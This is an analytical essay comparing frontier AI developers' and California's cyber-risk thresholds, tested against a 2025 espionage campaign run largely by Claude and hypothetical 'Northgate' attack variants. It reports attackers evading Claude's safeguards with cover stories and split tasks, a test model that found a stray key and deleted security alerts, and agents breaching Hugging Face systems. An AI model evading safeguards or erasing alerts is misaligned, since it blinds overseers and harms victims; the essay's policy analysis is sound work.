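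The campaign ran on Anthropic's model, so OpenAI's thresholds never applied to it, and comparing the campaign with them only tests their wording. A rival's model can affect OpenAI's obligations only by weakening them. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. A finding that the campaign's model was High could therefore have been used to argue for relaxing OpenAI's safeguards.

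### The campaign, clause by clause

| Clause | Threshold | Does the campaign meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "removes existing bottlenecks" | High | Probably |
| "end-to-end" | Both | Undecided |
| "reasonably hardened targets" | High | Undecided |
| "without human intervention" | Critical | No |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Critical | No for Claude alone, undecided for the attackers' whole system |

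The main bottleneck in a large espionage campaign is usually skilled people's time, and Graham estimates that Claude cut the need for it tenfold. Operators still had to check results and approve the next stage, so "removes" is a strong word for that reduction. But OpenAI describes the risk behind the High threshold as "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", which is very close to what the attackers did.

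Whether the campaign meets the High threshold then depends largely on the word "including". In the April 2025 text, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks, "including by" automating whole attacks or the use of software flaws. If those two routes are only examples, the campaign probably meets the threshold on the bottleneck clause alone, however many steps people approved. If they are the only routes, the answer also depends on whether Claude automated the operation. OpenAI seems to treat them as the only routes. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document for a coding model released that November, refers to the "two" avenues for evaluating cyber harm that the framework describes.

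The campaign covered every stage up to the theft of data, but it is less clear that Claude automated the operation. The High threshold doesn't mention human involvement, whereas the Critical threshold for software flaws includes the words "without human intervention". If that difference is deliberate, as a lawyer would normally assume, version B of the Northgate attack could show High capability despite its three approvals. But OpenAI tests for end-to-end ability on ranges where nobody helps the model, which suggests that by automation it means something closer to unaided completion. If the attacks regularly failed unless operators caught Claude's mistakes, Claude automated most of the labour but not the operation. Anthropic has not published enough to show whether the campaign met this part of the threshold.

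OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened". IAPS pointed to basic gaps such as default passwords, though one would expect organisations like the victims to be fairly well defended. In the November system card, OpenAI concedes that its own practice networks do not represent a hardened target, because they lack defences and monitoring that could disrupt the model. An intrusion into a real technology company might be better evidence than tests on those networks, if outsiders could find out how well the company had protected itself.

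The campaign clearly fails the clause "without human intervention", because even one approval of a break-in is an intervention in the ordinary sense. The clause is part of the software-flaw route. The campaign would fail that route anyway, since Anthropic did not report zero-day exploits for many hardened systems.

For attacks on whole networks, the Critical threshold instead depends on whether the model needs more than a high-level goal. According to Klein, an operator entered a target and clicked a button, so the attackers' system as a whole arguably started with little more than a high-level goal, though operators later gave it further direction. The instances of Claude inside the system had much less freedom, because the attackers gave them small tasks and hid the real goal.

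The campaign also fails this route on novelty. A Critical model has to devise "novel strategies", and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. OpenAI's examples of novelty are new zero-day exploits and new methods of command and control (communicating with hijacked machines). The campaign would therefore not have been Critical even if it had needed no human approvals. Version C of the Northgate attack, in which an agent steals the drawings after a one-line request, would not be Critical either, because the agent uses a published flaw and a stolen password. A model that could do this reliably to reasonably hardened companies would be High. The dispute about how much people did in 2025 therefore bears mostly on the High threshold, while the Critical threshold depends at least as much on whether the model can invent something.

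A model can also reach High without running an operation at all, if it automates the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities.

The framework does have a category, Long-range Autonomy, that is close to a pure test of autonomy. It covers the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". The campaign probably doesn't demonstrate this ability, since people chose the targets and redirected Claude at least some of the time. But OpenAI lists Long-range Autonomy only as a research category, which means that OpenAI studies it but has not set a threshold for it. It was part of a broader tracked category, Model Autonomy, until the April 2025 version, when OpenAI moved it because it judged the threat models not mature enough. The category's main consequence is a report on safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI requires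 only if the model is already High or Critical in another category.

### How OpenAI's reading has moved

OpenAI has paraphrased its thresholds several times since the campaign became public, and the paraphrases differ materially from the formal wording.

The first came on 10 December 2025, four weeks after Anthropic's report. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It explained that a High model could either break into a well-defended system remotely through a flaw nobody knew about or "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations".

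Assisting an operation is a much lower threshold than automating one. Under this paraphrase, the unit of hazard is closer to uplift than to a whole operation, and it hardly matters whether an operator approved three steps or thirty. The campaign would almost certainly meet the threshold. Its sustained activity alerted Anthropic, which leaves some room to dispute "stealthy", but nothing in the public account shows that the victims had noticed. Even version A of the Northgate attack, where the model writes a single program, might count if the program saved enough time, though OpenAI didn't say how much assistance is meaningful.

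The looser language did not replace the formal definition, which OpenAI used again in its February 2026 safety documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company complies with new laws, contrasts with the looser language. It sorts cyber risk into three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 reuse most of the wording of High and Critical. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies", and one of its examples is "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations".

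That example could describe the 2025 campaign. In December, meaningful help with an intrusion was a sign of High capability, but in May, material help with an active operation belonged to the bottom tier. These classifications are compatible if they depend on how complex the operation is and how familiar its methods are, but the campaign was complex and used familiar methods.

The other tiers don't resolve this. Tier 2 requires "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Its examples include scaling up existing attacks, which fits the campaign, but also technical novelty, which doesn't. The tier could apply even though the attackers were state-sponsored, because it concerns what the model could do for a small group. Tier 3's examples include "self-directed campaign orchestration", so if Claude planned the attacks itself, the campaign had something in common with all three tiers.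 OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the tiers supplement the thresholds and don't override them.

The third paraphrase concerns the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a Critical model as one that can find new flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks "without a person guiding each step". The formal criteria, further down the same page, still read "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the looser phrase two days later.

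The two phrases allow very different amounts of human involvement. A person who approves a break-in has intervened, but has not guided each step. Between approvals, Claude chose what to scan, which exploit to write and which passwords to try. The human role in the campaign therefore fits the later phrase but not the original one. Even if each phase counts as a step, so that people were present at most steps, reading a summary and approving it is not much like guidance.

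The campaign would not meet the rest of the paraphrase. The one exploit Anthropic describes in detail used a flaw of a well-known type, and a handful of intrusions into unnamed organisations doesn't show an ability to break many well-protected systems. OpenAI also paraphrased only the software-flaw route, and hasn't offered a similarly relaxed version of "given only a high level desired goal".

### From November 2025 to the first High rating

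| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after Anthropic published its report. To test for High capability, OpenAI looked for three skills it had found in every past incident of severe harm it analysed: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. The model solved most of the practice-network scenarios but was not consistent enough for High. OpenAI argued that a pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones, is incompatible with the scaled operations that define High capability.

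The campaign is a fairly direct counterexample. Claude's reports were unreliable, but the attackers could still work at scale because people checked them. OpenAI was measuring the consistency of the model alone, and a group that adds a few minutes of human attention per attack can get by with a less consistent model. (The mistakes may well have cost the attackers some targets, so consistency still matters.)

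Irregular, which tested the same model for OpenAI, concluded that it would give "only limited assistance" to a moderately skilled attacker. Graham estimated a tenfold gain for the campaign. Those judgements concern different models, and Irregular had little time to experiment with the software around the model, whereas the attackers had built their own. But the size of the gap suggests that tests of a model working mostly by itself can badly underestimate what it adds to a well-organised team. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these ratings, recommended considering ways to evaluate cyber harm beyond the framework's two. The system card does not mention the campaign as a reason.

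GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but applied the safeguards because the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests and High could not be ruled out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, which is narrower than the High threshold. It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying more flatly that the model "hits 'high'".

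The test for whole attacks had 15 scenarios on simulated networks, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of them, up from eight for its predecessor. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. This standard is generous, since a model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would pass 81 percent of the time. It may be the right standard for an attacker with many targets, but passing doesn't establish that a model can automate an operation reliably.

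One of the three scenarios the model failed was the one most like a defended network, where it had to avoid setting off too many alarms. In early runs it set off the alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake, and once it fixed this, the model failed. So the first High rating was based on success against networks with few defences, although the threshold specifies reasonably hardened ones.

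GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of orchestration. Irregular ran its tests with the agent's requests for permission turned off. The agent sometimes stopped anyway, either to ask for hints or because it had given up, and Irregular restarted it. Restarting an agent adds persistence but no expertise, much like approving summaries without reading them. Irregular did not count the restarts as human help, which seems right, and by the same reasoning some of the approvals in the campaign should count as little help.

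In the same system card, OpenAI concluded that the most serious hacking risks are best judged by "operations or campaigns, rather than discrete actions". It was worried about sustained efforts that combine many capabilities for purposes such as espionage, and it put routine phishing and simple malware in a separate category. The 2025 campaign was clearly a sustained effort of this kind. OpenAI also wrote that AI often contributes to such operations by reducing human, time or cost bottlenecks, which it can do while people are still involved.

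### The Astra decision

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It had already suspended some training because of a separate incident in which agents running a hacking test broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face.

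The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's response was more like a partial halt. It delayed parts of Astra's development and held back some large training runs, but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted the main paused run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI says the new safeguards were sufficient by then. They included stronger refusals, limits on who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions by the model itself.

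OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, repeats both April 2025 criteria for Critical and concludes that Astra meets the threshold, which requires only one of them. Most of the evidence concerns software flaws:

- Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, though OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the answers in training.
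- On a newer set of flaws, disclosed after the model's training data ended, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- It broke 10 of 22 targets modelled on components like those in OpenAI's internal systems, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They gave it a goal, source code, common research tools and up to 64 subagents, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra took 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. It broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

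That request was technically a human intervention. People checked the result, judged it inadequate and sent the model back with a new instruction, as the campaign's operators also seem to have done at some of their approval points. OpenAI still treated the browser attack as evidence for a threshold that includes the words "without human intervention". This is reasonable, because the experts contributed no hacking knowledge beyond pointing out that the target was too easy, and Astra broke the operating system without any reported correction. But the decision shows that OpenAI uses some common sense in applying the phrase, and its later wording about "guiding each step" describes its practice better than the formal criterion does.

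The evidence for the whole-attack route was weaker. Astra solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once and succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had scored zero seven months earlier. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, however, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI withheld the names of the tested products because some might still be unpatched, so Irregular's result is hard to compare with OpenAI's own attacks on browsers and operating systems. When AISI tested Astra on a defended network, the model finished every run that the infrastructure allowed. This strengthens the case for end-to-end ability, but the test came three months after the rating.

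OpenAI's safeguards for Astra fit the campaign better than the threshold does. They are meant to address users who combine individually harmless steps across sessions, accounts and tools, which is how the 2025 attackers disguised their work. For its most serious scenarios, such as the disruption of critical infrastructure, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs. That uplift is much the same even if a person approves each stage.

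### The rewrite of the framework

When OpenAI published its thresholds in April 2025, it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was close to that threshold, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. This complaint is slightly odd because OpenAI had already replaced the 2023 version in 2025.

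The measures OpenAI announced the same day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cover the security of its research environments, the monitoring of models' reasoning, and alignment research. These are changes to safeguards and don't require a new definition of a dangerous model. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra, its first Critical model, using the exact wording of the April 2025 criteria, so the promised update either came too late for that rating or didn't change the cyber thresholds. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the thresholds in the following months.

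## The cyber thresholds of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI's thresholds still refer to whole attacks and, in one criterion, to the absence of human intervention. Google DeepMind and Meta once used similar wording, but their thresholds now refer to how much a model helps an attacker. Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, had no binding cyber threshold in its main safety policy at the time of the campaign. Whether the campaign crossed a threshold therefore depends on which company's policy is applied and, for Google DeepMind and Meta, on the year of the policy.

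### Google DeepMind's move from autonomy to uplift

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published on 17 May 2024, is based on critical capability levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk unless the company adds safeguards. Version 1.0 had two for hacking. A model reached Cyber autonomy level 1 if it was "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". It reached Cyber enablement level 1 if it was "capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

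Google gave a separate reason for each level. People with limited expertise could already attack weakly protected organisations, so the danger was that automation would make those attacks cheaper and larger in scale. Severe attacks on major targets required expertise at many stages, and a model might help an amateur complete the difficult stages.

Human approvals matter under the autonomy level because of the word "fully". In version B of the Northgate attack, the agent stops three times for a person's approval, so the attack is not fully automated. Version C is fully automated, and Northgate's outdated customer portal is a fair example of a limited security posture. Approvals make no difference under the enablement level, because an amateur who approves three steps without really understanding them has still carried out the attack.

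The 2025 campaign fits neither level. People approved the main steps, so the attack was not fully automated, and those people were skilled members of a state-sponsored group that had built its own attack framework. The group also chose major organisations in advance, whereas the autonomy level describes opportunistic attacks on whatever is easy to enter. Neither level covers a skilled group that automates most of an attack on a major target, even though such an attack is arguably worse than the one the autonomy level describes.

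However, these thresholds depended on what a model could do, so the campaign alone could not settle whether a model had reached them. Google counted abilities that a model gained from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding", so it would not have mattered whether Claude or the attackers' code did the orchestration. A model that can do most of the work against large companies may well be able to do all of it against small ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes completed the undefended Equifax simulation without any approvals. If Google's 2024 wording had applied to that model, it would have been hard to rule out that the model had reached the autonomy level.

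By 22 September 2025, about a week after Anthropic detected the campaign and well before it became public, Google had dropped both levels. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a single level, Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is a world without generative AI.

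A rough calculation shows that human approvals hardly matter under this wording. The additional expected harm is the number of successful attacks the model adds, multiplied by the average harm per success. Suppose the "handful" of intrusions in the campaign was four. On Graham's estimate, the same staff could have attacked about three organisations by hand, and might have entered none of them or all three. Claude would then have added between one and four intrusions. The approvals affect this result only by taking up the operators' time. If each target needed three ten-minute approvals, as at Northgate, dropping them all would have saved the group 15 hours across thirty targets, or about two working days.

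Human involvement can even increase the uplift. An operator who notices that a stolen password doesn't work and tells Claude to find another may turn a failed attack into a successful one. The operator's help is evidence that the model fell short of the 2024 autonomy level, even though the extra intrusion is evidence that the model is dangerous under the uplift level.

Whether the attackers' model would have reached the uplift level depends mostly on the scale of the harm. The level covers everything that attackers could do with a model. One campaign that adds one to four intrusions is not "severe scale" in any ordinary sense, but two hundred like it would add 200 to 800. Google puts no number on "severe", so anyone applying the level has to guess how many groups would build such a system and how much damage each intrusion would do. This is the main drawback of the uplift wording, because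 outsiders can't easily check an estimate of harm across all future attackers, whereas anyone with complete logs can see whether a person approved a break-in.

The new wording does close the gap into which the campaign fell. It names no type of attacker, so a state-sponsored group counts. (The equivalent level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers only "low to medium resourced actors".)

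Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, keeps the cyber wording. It raises the recommended security for the model's weights from level 2 to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This change would have made no difference to the 2025 group, which did not need to steal a model because it could open accounts.

Version 3.1 also introduces tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The campaign seems to fit that description, but Google has no tracked level for hacking. It has created them only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the risks of automated AI research and misaligned models, though it may add others. A model that made campaigns like this one routine, without causing severe harm, would therefore not reach any cyber level.

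Real incidents can still affect the safeguards on a model that has reached the uplift level. Google considers how often people have tried to misuse models of that kind, and frequent attempts call for stronger protection. It also considers what rival models offer, because its own release adds less risk if an equally capable model is already available with weaker safeguards. The campaign is evidence on both points, since it showed that a state-sponsored group would misuse such a model, but also that one was already on the market with safeguards that attackers could get around with a cover story.

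### Meta's well-protected corporate network

Meta defines its thresholds by the outcomes it wants to prevent. This ties a model directly to real harm but depends on realistic scenarios, which are hard to write and test. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February 2025, listed as its first cyber outcome the "automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" (Meta, 2025). Examples of such protection were full patching and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The accompanying scenario involved "complete end to end automation" of an operation such as stealing a company's critical intellectual property. The operation also had to be quick, or much cheaper than hiring hackers on the black market.

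The campaign does not meet the automation condition, since operators approved the main steps. It probably meets the speed condition, because Claude took between one and six hours in the two examples that Anthropic timed.

The condition on the target is as hard to judge as OpenAI's "reasonably hardened". The gaps that IAPS pointed to, such as default passwords, would fall short of best practice. A flaw of a well-known type is weaker evidence that a target fell short, because it can exist in software that the company wrote itself and that has no patch. The stolen logins are also weak evidence. Multi-factor authentication stops an intruder who has only an employee's password, but certificates and the accounts that programs use often work without a second factor, even at careful companies.

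Version C of the Northgate attack was fully automated, but it would not count either, because Northgate had left its portal unpatched. Meta's outcome required as much automation as Google's 2024 autonomy level, but against a much better defended target.

Meta then asked how much the model contributed. A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. In that case Meta would stop development until it found adequate safeguards. Claude almost certainly did not uniquely enable the campaign, since a state-sponsored group could have used more people or a different model. More generally, once two companies have equally capable models, neither is unique, and both could escape the Critical rating however dangerous they are.

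The High threshold was much easier to reach. It required only "significant uplift" towards a scenario, such as a large improvement on the tasks that the scenario involves. A tenfold saving of labour in real intrusions looks like significant uplift, with or without approvals. A Meta model that performed as Claude did in the campaign would therefore probably have been High, which Meta's table labelled "Do not release". Full automation was in practice a condition only for the Critical rating. (Meta admitted that nobody could yet measure uplift definitively, and left the final assessment to senior staff.)

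Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April. Its first cyber outcome is that a model "substantially lowers the barrier" to a cyberattack, or makes one cheaper, when the attack kills or injures people on a large scale or causes significant financial losses.

| Condition | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
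| Automation | Complete; the campaign fails | None in the outcome or scenario |
| Target's security | Best practice; unknown | Typical for that kind of organisation; probably met |
| Model's contribution | Unique for Critical, significant for High | A material factor for High; met |
| Harm | Theft of critical intellectual property is enough | Mass casualties or significant financial loss; no public evidence |

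The human approvals no longer affect whether the campaign meets the threshold, and the main obstacle is now the amount of harm required. A threshold based on harm suits ransomware better than espionage, because the theft of a government agency's files may injure nobody and cost little money, yet matter enormously to that government. Meta still gives the theft of a company's critical intellectual property as an example of an attacker's goal, so the proprietary information that Claude extracted from one technology company might count if the loss was large enough. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the victims' losses.

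Autonomy still matters in Meta's tests, which begin with simple hacking exercises. If a model gets ten attempts at each exercise and solves fewer than 75 percent of them in every category, Meta concludes that its risk is moderate or lower. The test is sensitive, because a model with a 13 percent chance of solving an exercise on each attempt would reach 75 percent if the attempts are independent. Meta treats a model that reaches 75 percent in any category as High risk until it has tested the model on harder exercises.

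One of the harder exercises is to break into a network of several machines with standard defences. Another tests a component skill by having the model automate "any step" of an attack that is currently a bottleneck. Meta's example of a result that would confirm a High rating is a model completing at least one realistic attack on a corporate network, from start to finish, without setting off an alert. Carrying out a whole attack is now evidence of uplift, whereas in 2025 it was part of the definition of the harm.

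The consequences are milder than before, at least on paper, because the label for High has changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also promises to update a model's public safety report when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, and gives involvement in a major incident as an example. This commitment is modest, but it sets no minimum level of autonomy, so an espionage campaign run on a Meta model could require an updated report even if people had approved every step.

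### Anthropic's policy during and after the campaign

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May and was in force throughout the campaign. It set thresholds for two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. "Cyber Operations" was the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation. Anthropic described it as "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" and gave "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" as one example.

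That example comes closer to describing the campaign than any Google DeepMind or Meta threshold. Because it uses the word "enhance", the operators' approvals don't matter. The attackers certainly used Claude in extensive intrusions, though how much of the orchestration Claude did is uncertain. The word "destructive" fits less well, because the group stole data and is not known to have damaged any systems.

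But matching this description had no automatic consequences. Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present", and that defensive uses of the same abilities might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and record notable results. It would also consider giving different users different levels of access. It left the decision on a threshold to a future version of the policy.

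The policy was much stricter about the dangers that did have thresholds. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply stronger safeguards. If there had been a binding threshold with the same wording as the Cyber Operations entry, the campaign would have made it very hard to show that any Claude model as capable as the one the attackers used was far enough below it.

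Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February, three months after the company reported the campaign. Its table of thresholds has four rows:

- help with producing known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help with producing new kinds
- AI systems with the opportunity to commit high-stakes sabotage
- automated research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself

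The table has no row for cyberattacks. This may be because the policy covers only the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a handful of intrusions is far less severe. A cyber row set at the same severity would probably not have covered the campaign, though it might have covered a model that could shut down several countries' power grids.

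Even if version 3.0 had included a cyber row, that row would have bound Anthropic less tightly than a threshold in the 2025 policy. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic did not announce a cyber threshold in later revisions. As of July 2026, the current version was 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. According to Anthropic's (2026) change notes for the policy, the three updates after February clarified the threshold for AI research, gave more power over external reviews to a trust that helps govern the company, and revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

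Anthropic does have cyber tiers in another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with a new California law. In its announcement, Anthropic says the framework covers "cyber offense" and has a tiered system for evaluating models against each type of risk. The announcement does not give the wording of the tiers, so one cannot tell from it whether three human approvals would keep an attack out of any of them. Anthropic published the framework about three months after the campaign, too late to affect the response.

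Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. It is a little odd, then, that the policy's table has no entry for hacking when the legal document has tiers for it.

Anthropic evidently thinks some cyber capabilities could be catastrophic. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a June 2026 proposal to let governments stop the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The proposal would apply only to the largest developers, and one of its four risk categories concerns cyber vulnerabilities.

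### Enforcement without a threshold

Anthropic did not need a cyber threshold to ban the attackers' accounts or improve its classifiers. The 2025 policy's baseline for every Claude model already required enforcing the rules for users and running automated detection. The banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied averaged about sixteen a week, and the Responsible Scaling Policy had no binding cyber threshold at any time that year.

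This approach let Anthropic ban accounts during its ten-day investigation without first deciding whether an attack with four to six human decisions per target was autonomous. A company that waited for proof of full automation before acting would have left the group's accounts open. The approach would also let Anthropic ban the attacker in version A of the Northgate attack, who only wants one small program.

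But a ban affects only one user, who may return under another name or switch to a downloadable model. If a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to protect the model to a standard it chose in advance, which affects everyone who uses the model. Anthropic announced no such finding after the campaign, so the policy did not require it to bring its cyber safeguards up to a particular standard, and outsiders had no published standard for judging the improved classifiers.

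A threshold might not have changed the outcome. If Anthropic had used wording like OpenAI's High threshold, it could have argued that the operators' checks kept the campaign below that threshold. But it would at least have had to make that argument, and probably explain how often the operators corrected Claude.

### How far the companies agree

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds, one for models that let non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and one for models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. Its February 2026 report includes a table of its six members' thresholds as they stood that January. The wording there shows less agreement than the report suggests:

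| Company | Automating a whole attack | Finding new flaws | Well-protected targets | Attacker's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Anthropic | Possibly | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | No | Not stated |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Low to medium, or expert |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

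Only Meta and OpenAI clearly refer to automating a whole attack, and only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is. Anthropic is marked "possibly" because its phrase "enhance or automate" does not require automating the whole attack. The Forum may have relied on parts of the policies that its table leaves out. Meta, for example, distinguishes between high-skill and low-skill attackers elsewhere in its policy. Meta dropped complete automation from its definition two months later. Unless another member has since added it, OpenAI is the only one of the six whose thresholds still clearly include it.

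The Forum also lists Anthropic's Cyber Operations entry as a capability threshold, but Anthropic had put the entry on its investigation list because it had not set a threshold for cyber operations. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect eleven days after the Forum's report came out.

The companies agree most about new software flaws, which five of the six mention. The campaign would probably not meet this criterion because it lacked novelty, which is also why it falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Microsoft's Critical level includes help for "a well-resourced and expert actor", which fits the attackers unusually well, but that level also requires "novel and effective strategies" against hardened targets.

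The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies combine several evaluations with other sources of evidence, since a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests looking at whether a model can find new flaws, write complex malware or move through a network, either on its own or by helping a person. It specifies that the model must act autonomously for only one indicator, an attack on a hardened target, so the operators' approvals would affect only that indicator.

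The Forum gives real incidents a less direct role. It wants companies to update their threat models (descriptions of how attackers might use AI) when new incident reports appear. Under that advice, the campaign should have led companies to test their models with custom attack software and a few minutes of human help per target. The Forum leaves open how to compare a small gain for many novices with a large gain for one capable group, such as the 2025 attackers.

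## California's and the European Union's definitions of cyber risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if an AI model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The European Union's definition of cyber risk has no such condition. Google DeepMind and Meta removed full automation from their cyber thresholds by editing their own documents, but California would have to pass a new law to remove its condition.

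Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign and six weeks before the company made it public. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so it did not apply to the campaign, but the campaign is a good test of the law's wording.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be either death or serious injury to over 50 people, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. It must also come from the model doing one of these things:

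- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

The rules use different units of hazard for weapons and for cyberattacks. The weapons rules cover a model that helps someone, a form of uplift, while the cyberattack rules cover only a model that acts more or less alone. A model that helped a terrorist release nerve gas would be covered even if the terrorist directed every step, but a model that helped hackers shut down a city's hospitals might not be.

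SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what safeguards it applies. Anthropic's compliance framework, which includes cyber tiers, is one example. This part of the law works as a capability trigger, and because SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds, a company can base its own on uplift.

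The reporting duty is an event trigger. It applies to four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident | Would the campaign count? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No, the attackers only opened accounts |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Depends on the harm floor and on the operators' supervision |
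| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No, Anthropic reported neither |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No, the attackers deceived Claude |

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If the campaign had qualified, Anthropic would have had to report it to the state by about the start of October 2025, about six weeks before it told the public. The public still might not have learned of it sooner, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

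### The harm floor

On the public evidence, the campaign falls far short of the harm floor. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so it could meet it only through property losses. If the "handful" of successful intrusions was four, the victims would have had to lose more than $250 million each on average.

Under SB 53, property includes intangible property, so trade secrets count. But a thief who copies a secret leaves the original in place, and the owner loses property only to the extent that the secret is now worth less. A government agency whose files reach a foreign intelligence service may suffer serious damage that isn't damage to property. The law also disregards any fall in the value of equity, so a $2 billion drop in a victim's market value after news of a break-in would not count toward the damage threshold.

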